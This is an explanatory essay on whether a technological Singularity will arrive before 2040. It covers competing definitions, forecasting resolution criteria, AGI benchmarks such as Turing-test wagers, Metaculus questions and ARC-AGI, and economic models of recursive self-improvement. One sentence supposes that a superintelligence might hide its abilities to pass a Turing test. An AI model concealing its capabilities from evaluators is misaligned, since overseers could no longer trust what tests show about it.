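# Whether a technological Singularity will occur before 2040, and what would count as one

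## The word "Singularity" and what a dated forecast requires

The technological Singularity is a hypothesised transition in which technology transforms human affairs abruptly and radically. In most accounts, people build artificial intelligence that out-thinks them, and the world then changes faster than they can adapt. Writers have proposed dates for the Singularity since the 1960s, but they define it differently. Some mean the arrival of a superhuman mind, others a great acceleration of progress, and others a point past which nobody can foresee anything. A forecast that the Singularity will come before 2040 can therefore be true under one definition and false under another.

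Three terms recur in these accounts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do, at human level or better. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability grows faster and faster. One of these need not lead to another. AGI might stay near the human level for decades, and each improvement a superintelligence makes to itself might be harder than the one before.

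### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) opens with two early statements of the idea. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. An "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed all the intellectual activities of any person could also design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. An "intelligence explosion" would follow.

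Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also didn't separate the first such machine from the intelligence explosion, because he thought the machine would "unquestionably" bring on the explosion. If the two events are years apart, a forecaster has to say which one the date refers to.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word with an essay for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, expected technology to create entities with greater than human intelligence and listed four ways this might happen: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, people could become so closely linked to computers that the two together count as superhuman, or biology could improve the human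 brain. Only some of these are AI in the ordinary sense. Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, so he gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

Vinge was less exact about what would count as the Singularity. He called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would differ from us in kind, much as we differ from dogs, and he thought a thousand years of dog thoughts might never add up to one human insight. He did not say whether weak superhumanity would be enough to cause the Singularity.

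The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea further in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected computers to reach human-level intelligence by 2029, which they would show by passing a Turing test (a conversation in which judges cannot tell the machine from a person). He put the Singularity in 2045. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs the calculation behind the 2045 date roughly as follows.

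Kurzweil estimated the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ computations per second. He projected that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second, and that the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion times as much money, so each year's new hardware would add at least 10²⁶ computations per second, the capacity of all living human brains. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and a year's production would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

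The billion-fold figure is Kurzweil's criterion. He considered the early 2030s but ruled them out because he thought the events of those years would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts rightly found this puzzling, since it is unclear why doubling the species' thinking capacity in a single year would transform nothing when a billion-fold increase would. The figure could serve as an upper bound, a level by which something dramatic should surely have happened, but nothing in the calculation shows that the change would happen at that level. Kurzweil also made a smaller mistake by comparing a flow (hardware made in a year) with a stock (all the brains now alive).

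Kurzweil, the best-known believer in the Singularity, does not expect it before 2040 by his own definition, though it could come sooner under someone else's. A billion-fold rise between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s means about thirty doublings, one every five or six months. At that steady pace, yearly production at the end of 2039 would be between a few hundred thousand and a million times human capacity, still about a thousand times too small to meet his threshold.

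### Bostrom's three claims

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get people to examine the idea properly. As Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, records, he invited 34 people to write comments on Vinge; thirteen of them did, and Vinge replied. One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that "the singularity" could refer to at least three distinct things:

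- **Verticality:** there comes a time when technology develops extremely fast, so that the curve of progress looks almost vertical.
- **Superintelligence:** people create an intelligence greater than their own.
- **Unpredictability:** there comes a time beyond which prediction fails. Bostrom stressed how strong this claim is. It means that knowledge of the world after the Singularity cannot be had at all, which is much more than saying that we happen to have little of it.

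Sandberg later counted nine meanings of "Singularity" in the literature, including the point at which accelerating progress begins to slow. But he found the same three main groupings and credited Bostrom with identifying them first.

Some of these claims could be true without the others. Bostrom thought that mature nanotechnology without superintelligence would bring very fast progress by today's standards, but he would not have called that a singularity. He also doubted that Unpredictability would hold even if the other two did. For example, one might predict that a superintelligence would spread into space, or that, if its makers made no serious mistake, it would have the values they gave it.

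Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, so Bostrom asked what we should conclude if Verticality and Superintelligence turn out to be true but Unpredictability turns out to be false. Was there no Singularity, or was there one whose nature Vinge had got wrong?

The answer depends on which of the three claims belong to the definition and which are predictions about the thing defined. If an astronomer says that a bright comet will arrive in March, and a dim one arrives, the comet still came and the astronomer was wrong about its brightness. But if all three claims are part of what "Singularity" means, then no Singularity occurred if any one of them fails. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, though one worth clearing up. It also matters financially to people who have bet on the outcome.

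In his reply Vinge leaned towards treating superintelligence as the Singularity itself. He wrote that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating it, and that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. But he kept a mild form of Unpredictability, in which progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively less understandable than progress in the past. His 1993 essay is also ambiguous, because it calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and, some paragraphs later, applies the same phrase to the intellectual runaway. Lorrey (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, quotes a message in which Hanson concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, described the essential change as the development of creativity and intellect that surpass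 those of present-day humans, which again emphasizes Superintelligence.

Another problem with defining the Singularity by unpredictability is that it makes the event relative to the observer, as Bostrom (1997) noted in *Re: Black Goo*, a message to a mailing list. If one person can make some meaningful prediction about what comes next, the Singularity does not occur for that person, however wildly everything else accelerates. The definition still has supporters. The blogger Miessler, in *What the Singularity Actually Means*, takes "we are close to the Singularity" to be a claim about our forecasting, and adds that benchmark scores are almost no help in judging it. That seems right, but it leaves open what evidence would help.

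### The parts of a forecast with a date

Anyone who wants to check a forecast in 2040 needs four things from the person who made it in 2026.

A dated forecast needs an event described clearly enough that people who disagree about the future can agree on whether it has happened. "Technology transforms human affairs" is too vague, but an operational test, meaning a stated observation or measurement that decides the matter, might be clear enough. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, follows earlier work in giving the hypothesis three components: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Forecasters can measure a quantity and its growth, but there is no standard statistic for a discontinuity in human history. A test therefore has to substitute something measurable,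 and critics can question whether the substitute is adequate.

"Before 2040" means by the end of 31 December 2039. Economists will estimate the output of 2039 during 2040 and revise the figure for years afterwards, so the forecaster should say whether the event or the publication has to fall before the deadline, and which revision counts.

A dated forecast also needs a source of data, either someone's figures or someone's judgement. Vinge listed "symptoms" of an approaching Singularity, including the automation of increasingly high-level jobs and ideas that spread ever faster. These are reasonable things to watch, but he did not say what level they must reach for the Singularity to have occurred.

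Finally, the forecast needs a rule for unclear cases. The data may stop being published, two sources may conflict, or the event may only partly happen. The usual remedy is to name an arbiter, a person or body that decides cases the wording doesn't settle. Forecasters call the whole written rule for settling a question its resolution criterion.

Good and Vinge each supplied only an event and a time limit, and Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, even allowed that the event might not be recognisable. Kurzweil came closest to a full specification because his criterion is a number, but it depends on an estimate of human capacity, which is very uncertain. In 1993 Vinge reported a workshop at which some participants placed the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others suspected a factor as large as ten billion. At Kurzweil's growth rate,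 that ten-million-fold difference moves the date on which production reaches any given multiple of human capacity by about a decade.

Even a perfectly precise test can give the wrong answer. It gives a false positive if its conditions are met when no Singularity has happened, and a false negative if they are not met when one has.

### One world, several verdicts

Imagine the following state of affairs on 31 December 2039.

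Suppose AI systems outperform the best human specialists in every intellectual field anyone has examined, including AI design, and now design their own successors. Each new generation still takes about a year and brings about the same gain as it did ten years earlier, because the easy improvements are gone and the need for chips, electricity and long experiments slows work on new ideas. By Kurzweil's estimate of what a brain does, the year's new hardware has a thousand times the capacity of all living human brains. World output grew by 6% in 2039, about twice its usual pace. Forecasts of elections, harvests and prices are as accurate as ever, although people can follow the newest proofs and designs only in outline. A few million people are augmented, meaning that technology has raised their abilities well beyond the natural human range. The typical unaugmented person earns a tenth as much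 as the typical augmented person.

| What someone means by the Singularity | Has it happened? | The fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine, or Bostrom's Superintelligence | Yes | AI surpasses the best people in every field examined |
| Vinge's superhuman intelligence, with progress that people understand less well | Yes | People follow the newest work only in outline |
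| Good's intelligence explosion | No | AI improves AI, but at a steady rate |
| Kurzweil's billion-fold expansion | No | The year's hardware is a thousand times human capacity |
| Bostrom's Verticality | Disputed | Growth has doubled, and Bostrom set no threshold |
| Explosive economic growth, at the common thresholds of 15% or 30% a year | No | Output grew by 6% |
| Bostrom's Unpredictability | No | Ordinary forecasts still work |
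| Ordinary earnings far behind those of augmented people | Yes, if a tenth is far behind | The ratio of typical earnings is 0.1 |

Some of these verdicts are firmer than others. The "no" for the intelligence explosion assumes a measure on which equal yearly gains represent equal gains in capability, and someone using a different measure could find acceleration in the same machines. The "yes" on earnings depends on a chosen threshold. But better measurement would not make all the verdicts agree, because the rows on Superintelligence and economic growth are both clear and differ because they are about different things.

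Which test has failed here also depends on how the Singularity is defined. If it is the arrival of a superhuman mind, the growth test has produced a false negative, because the Singularity happened but barely showed in the national accounts. The test of machine intelligence has produced a false positive if the Singularity is a radical transformation of human life, since people in this world still vote, bring in harvests and worry about prices much as they did before.

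Suppose two people had bet in 2026 on "the Singularity before 2040" and written down no other terms. Each could make a reasonable case for having won. More evidence would not help an arbiter settle the bet, because the two already agree on all the facts.

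## Machines more intelligent than people as the test

The two bettors could have avoided their quarrel by agreeing that the Singularity is the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. This is close to what Vinge meant, since he treated superhuman intelligence as the cause and very fast progress as a side effect. If he was right, a test of intelligence has a large advantage over a test of economic growth or wages, because an examiner can question a machine as soon as it exists, whereas its effects on output can't be measured until firms buy it, regulators allow it and statisticians count what it made. Wars and financial crises can also change national income without affecting a machine's exam score.

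The difficulty is deciding which abilities to test. A computer beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, and human affairs went on much as before. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of the term "AGI" to researchers who disliked how projects like the chess computer had narrowed their field. A good test has to cover such a wide range of abilities that no specialised machine can pass. Several people have tried to specify one.

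### The wager between Kapor and Kurzweil

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The $20,000 at stake will go to the winner's charity. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out a much stricter test than a short chat. A committee of three runs it, with one member from each side of the wager and a third chosen by those two. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer to seem human. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. Candidates may lie about their lives.

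To pass, the computer must do two things:

- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from least human to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the foils. This catches a computer that every judge accepts as human but finds the least convincing of the four.

Kurzweil wins if a computer manages this before the end of 2029. He has not tried to win on weak evidence. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a teenage boy, had passed a Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking, posted a transcript and expected a long period of dubious claims.

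The rules still leave some questions for the committee to settle. Suppose a computer imitates people so well that the judges can only guess, and each judge names one of the four candidates as the machine. About one time in six, two or more judges will name the computer, and it will fail by chance. A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. They also exclude judges and foils whose intelligence has been enhanced by a machine, and they count using an external computer as an enhancement. Read strictly, this would exclude nearly everybody alive in 2029. The committee will presumably take it to mean that nobody may have help during the test.

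A more basic problem is that the test measures imitation. Kapor argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* that much of what people know about human experience is tacit, so a machine can't learn it from books. Even if he is right, a machine could still be far better than people at physics, medicine and programming. A judge might also expose a commercial chatbot by asking for something its makers have trained it to refuse, but the refusal would reflect company policy rather than a lack of intelligence. Conversely, a computer could pass by conversing well for two hours even if it couldn't hold down a job for two months.

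### Metaculus's exam and its two checklists

*Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) is a question on Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events. It asks whether a machine will outscore at least two of three graduate students in an exam before 2040. The students come from top-25 research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. Three expert interviewers spend two hours putting the same questions to the machine and the students, choosing questions that favour the humans, and a disinterested third party marks the answers blind. In November 2025, forecasters put the chance of a machine passing this test by the deadline at 96%.

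This is a better test of intellect than the wager, because pretending to be ordinary doesn't help the machine. But it only covers what someone can do in two hours. A system might outscore the students and still be hopeless at a year-long project, or cost so much to run that employers would rather hire the students. The rules are also out of date, because they let all four candidates use the internet and forbid only help from other people. The question assumes that the machine being examined is not available online, but a student could put the interviewers' questions to a rival chatbot, and the exam would then compare one AI with a student using another.

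Two other Metaculus questions use checklists. One now asks about "weakly general" AI, and an early version of it, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, describes its standard as arguably somewhat lower than parity. The other asks about the "first general" AI and has a more demanding list. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* reproduces most of that list in a copy from February 2026, and *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* gives the programming threshold.

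| | "Weakly general" AI | "First general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask hard questions that favour the humans |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Average 90% on a question set, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, that covers many subjects |
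| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Score 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks |
| Acting in an environment | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
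| Who judges | A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers is enough; if anyone disputes it, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote | Metaculus administrators decide whether the Turing test was well designed |

In both cases a single unified system has to do everything on the list.

The Winograd schemas show how an item on such a list can stop measuring what its author intended. Each one contains an ambiguous pronoun, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and the machine has to work out what is too big. The designers wanted to defeat programs that rely on word statistics without understanding the sentence. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes that statistical methods did far better than anyone had anticipated. This could mean that statistics can produce understanding or that the test was too easy, and the score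 alone isn't enough to tell which.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a February 2026 count by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI. He thought AI had met three of the four "weakly general" criteria and only the Atari game remained. But he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. A strict arbiter would want one system to meet all four criteria, and proof that its training data held fewer than ten SAT exams.

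Even a single system need not be general. The Effective Altruism Forum post *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would* gives the hypothetical example of a large language model trained further on SAT questions, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. This one network would do all the tasks and could talk about them, but there would be no reason to expect it to be good at anything else. The wording of the question does not rule out such a system.

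The "first general" list also has the opposite weakness. Because it includes manual dexterity, the question could stay open even if AI outdid every living scientist. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine leading models control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials the models placed only five dishes in the rack. They persistently struggled with grasping, which anyone building a model car does hundreds of times.

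Other people think the checklist is too easy. In April 2026 a small play-money market on Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, stood at 76%. Its creator will settle it on whether the system that meets the criteria feels general enough to call AGI, which is the kind of judgement the checklist was meant to replace.

### How long benchmarks last

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to resist narrow training. Each visual puzzle is new, so memorised answers should help little. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to generalise from a few examples as a core aspect of intelligence.

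OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. A sceptical forum post about the result, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, argued that chess programs, IQ tests and written exams had all failed to show general intelligence, and that models would probably be only somewhat better in two years. In the 2025 competition, the best of 1,455 teams reached 24%. That December, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, listed 37.6% for the best commercial model and 54% for a system built to refine a model's answers. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four competing teams passed 85% and the winner scored 91.25%.

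The sceptic was badly wrong about the pace, but the argument about tests holds up better and now applies to ARC-AGI-2 itself. Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Nobody would call such a model generally intelligent, yet it scored higher than the 2025 winner, though on a different set of puzzles.

Some benchmarks start with low scores because of how their makers select the questions. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed the 2,500 graduate-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam and rejected any that a leading AI model could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026), so low scores at the start were guaranteed. Those scores reveal little about the gap between machines and people, since no single person could answer most of the questions either. Rapid gains on one benchmark after another are good evidence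 that AI is improving fast, but using any one of them to date the Singularity would be arbitrary.

### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, puts a model into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. That May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two of the strongest models at the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember between moves.

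The argument about harnesses began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. By OpenAI's account, it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, yet it did poorly on these two-dimensional puzzle games. OpenAI blamed the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its own version let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and compress a long history so that it still fitted. With that version, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Chollet replied, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that a harness made for the benchmark is off limits, but general settings open to every customer are fair.

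ARC Prize now publishes scores from two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. Memory seems to have mattered more than extra thinking. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, compared with 35.2% on the Standard harness.

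The Standard score is better for comparing companies, because every model works under the same conditions. The 99.9% is more relevant to a forecast about whether a machine exists that can do these tasks, since people also keep their memories when they play games. Someone who had bet on "90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" without naming a harness would now be in a dispute.

Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

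The foundation nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. It had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. People could disagree about what counts as efficient. Astra needed fewer actions than people, but the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while electricity equal to the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost well under a cent. OpenAI defines AGI differently, in terms of economically valuable work, and an October 2026 EconoTimes report notes that neither score settles whether Astra meets that definition.

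Newer models have scored higher still, but the argument continues. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Faisal reports that it scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% on the Standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. Zvi, in *AI #197*, thought the new model was more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using an older rival.

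### Whether parity starts a Singularity

A machine that beat two of the three graduate students in 2031 would not by itself amount to a Singularity. The world already has eight billion human-level minds, and has had billions for generations without one. A machine that matches a good student and costs as much as one is a modest addition to the workforce. Kurzweil would agree that matching people is not enough, since he expects human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

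The reply is that the owners of a machine at parity could copy it, run it faster and set the copies to work on better AI, and Good's intelligence explosion would follow. This is the best reason to care about parity, but it also requires that success in a two-hour exam carries over to AI research, and that more researchers would speed up the research a great deal. Parity isn't necessary either, because a system that was excellent at AI research but very poor at casual conversation could start the same process while failing every Turing test.

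The length of the gap also matters to a forecast with a deadline. A February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed a forecast of 42 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. With that gap, the first system would have to arrive by about the middle of 2036 for superintelligence to arrive before 2040. With Kurzweil's sixteen years, parity would have had to come by the end of 2023. Parity in 2028 would therefore be strong evidence for superintelligence before 2040 only to someone who expects a short gap, and anyone who expects a gap at all would consider December 2039 too late.

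### Marking a superintelligence

Vinge's claim was about minds greater than ours, and none of these tests would show that a machine had one. A superintelligence could pass the Turing test only by hiding its abilities. It could score full marks on the Metaculus exam, but so could a machine slightly better than the best student. It might even lose marks for a correct answer that the marker couldn't follow.

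A test of superintelligence therefore has to use problems that are hard to solve and easy to check. Anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line even if no mathematician understands why it works. The result of a game is also easy to check, because a spectator who can't follow a chess program's moves can still see who won. Counting actions, as ARC-AGI-3 does, doesn't need an expert to grade it either, although no system can use fewer actions than the shortest possible solution requires.

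The test would also need stronger human opponents. ARC Prize's median member of the public and Metaculus's graduate students are suitable for testing parity with humans, but a superintelligence should beat the best specialists, and probably teams of them with good equipment, in nearly every field. The examiners should choose the fields and problems after the developers have frozen the system, so that nobody can train it for the test.

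Many fields have no quick check, so experts may disagree for decades about whether a new economic policy is better than the old one or whether a theory of history is right. ARC Prize plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. ARC Prize will face a version of the same problem, because someone has to decide whether an idea is both new and good.

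Examiners could instead wait to see whether the machine's drugs cure patients, its forecasts come true and its companies make money. Those are fair tests of a machine whose reasoning people can't follow, but they can take years, and the main appeal of testing intelligence directly was to avoid waiting for its effects.

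## AI that accelerates its own development as the test

If a Singularity starts with machines that design better machines, as in Good's intelligence explosion, anyone who measured that process speeding up inside a laboratory would detect it before it produced cures or profits, or changed wages or national income. They wouldn't need to understand a superintelligence's answers, only to notice that each generation of AI arrives sooner than the last or improves by a larger step.

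People who study this loop call it recursive self-improvement (RSI), but they disagree about when it has begun. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people use the term whenever a model's abilities help make better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. The loosest definition is useless as a test because engineers have used computers to design computers for decades.

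Public statements about recursive self-improvement often don't make clear what is improving. In a speech reported in *AI won't need to take orders from humans soon* (Mukherjee, 2025), former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said that "the computers are now doing self-improvement". His example was an AI that proposes candidates for a robotic biology laboratory to test, then uses the results to propose more. Such a loop could keep finding better candidates without making the AI better at building AI.

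*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) has a stricter criterion. A system must help build a successor that needs less work to achieve a similar gain, or that achieves a bigger gain with the same resources, and each later system must do the same.

### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

Let x be the capability of AI on some scale, and suppose AI does the work of improving AI. A simple model of the loop is

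dx/dt = a·x^(1+e)

where a is a constant. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, a·x^e, so e determines what happens to the growth rate as AI gets better. If e is zero, the rate stays the same and x grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If e is above zero, better AI grows faster. If e is below zero, improvements get harder to find more quickly than AI gets better at finding them, and the growth rate falls.

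Set x to 1 at the start and call the initial growth rate g. For any e other than zero, the solution is

x(t) = (1 − e·g·t)^(−1/e)

When e is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(e·g), and x goes to infinity. If g is 50% a year and e is 0.5, that happens after 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4 years. If e is zero or negative, x stays finite at all times.

| Years from the start | Capability if e = 0.5 | Growth rate if e = 0.5 | Capability if e = 0 | Capability if e = −0.5 |
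|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% a year | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 67% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 16 | 200% | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 3.5 | 64 | 400% | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Infinite | Infinite | 7.4 | 4 |
| 13 | – | – | 665 | 18 |

After a year the three cases are hard to tell apart, although one of them is three years from infinity. Small differences in e also change the date by years. If the process starts in January 2027 with g at 50%, it reaches infinity before 2040 whenever e is above about 0.15. With e at 0.1, it does so in 2047. One year in, the growth rate would be about 54% in the first case and 53% in the second, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish them.

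Nothing physical reaches infinity, so the model must have stopped applying by that date. A post by Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, rules out faster-than-exponential growth and treats exponential growth as the obvious alternative. It notes that exponential growth need not be an explosion, since a savings account paying 1% grows exponentially and never makes its owner suddenly rich. That is right, but exponential growth is not the only alternative. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

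For Ord, whether self-improvement leads to a true mathematical singularity or to growth that stays finite depends on the generation time, which is how long each AI takes to build its successor. Suppose each generation doubles capability and takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, infinitely many generations fit into two years. But if training and testing always take at least a month, no more than 156 generations fit between the start of 2027 and the end of 2039. Capability would then stay finite, though it could still grow enormously, and a test that required a true mathematical singularity would give a false negative.

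*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares AI that improves itself to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 new ones without counting the late ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

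Fermi's procedure is a good model for a test, though Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy. Fermi pulled out a control rod in steps, waiting after each one to see whether the neutron count levelled off. After the last step, the count kept climbing with the rod held still, so he knew the reaction sustained itself. AI laboratories add chips and staff every year instead of holding them constant, so a rising curve of AI progress doesn't show whether AI would keep accelerating without those additions.

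*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an acceleration as self-sustaining if AI is enough to speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute (the computing power used to train a model). The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which is possible in a mathematical model but which no arbiter could observe.

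### The return on research

To estimate e, economists look at how research has paid off so far. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, a developer can reach the same capability with half the computing power. Let R be the research input, and suppose that A grows at the rate

c·R^λ / A^β

with c a constant. λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. To keep the growth rate steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means that each doubling of the research input goes with λ/β doublings of efficiency. Call that ratio the return.

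If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so e equals λ − β. Since e is positive exactly when the return is above one, an explosion requires that each doubling of research input more than double the software's efficiency.

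Yudkowsky gives plausible arguments on both sides. The pessimistic one is that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each further step, so millions of John von Neumanns would get only logarithmically more done than one. The optimistic one is that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Neither helps much in estimating β for software.

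The measurements are closer to the question, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several. They take research inputs to have roughly tripled each year, since staff numbers grew two- or threefold and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. Dividing the growth of efficiency by that of the inputs (both in logarithms) gives these returns:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied return |
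|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| The whole development process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| The whole process, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

This table covers much of the argument about the intelligence explosion. The estimates fall on both sides of one, and the middle value is exactly one.

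Even a return well above one wouldn't settle the matter, because doubling the number of AI researchers doesn't double the research input if they all need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Economists have tried to estimate how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments, but their results are inconclusive. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that everyone in the industry is short of computing power, because what they have today results from decisions they made in 2024.

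Other bottlenecks come from the software. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power in a training run, and AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of a thousand. The run still needs about half as much computing power as before, so efficiency has only about doubled, and it can barely rise further until someone improves the other process. Some components also have a limit on how much they can improve. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Either limit would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which each advance speeds up the next for a while and then progress stops. In a July note on the paper, METR found none of the evidence for such limits overwhelming and said it couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

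### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues also calculate how strong the loop would have to be today to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. By their figures, each extra ECI point requires roughly 15% more efficient software. With a return on research of one, the loop therefore sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had raised its research productivity by that much.

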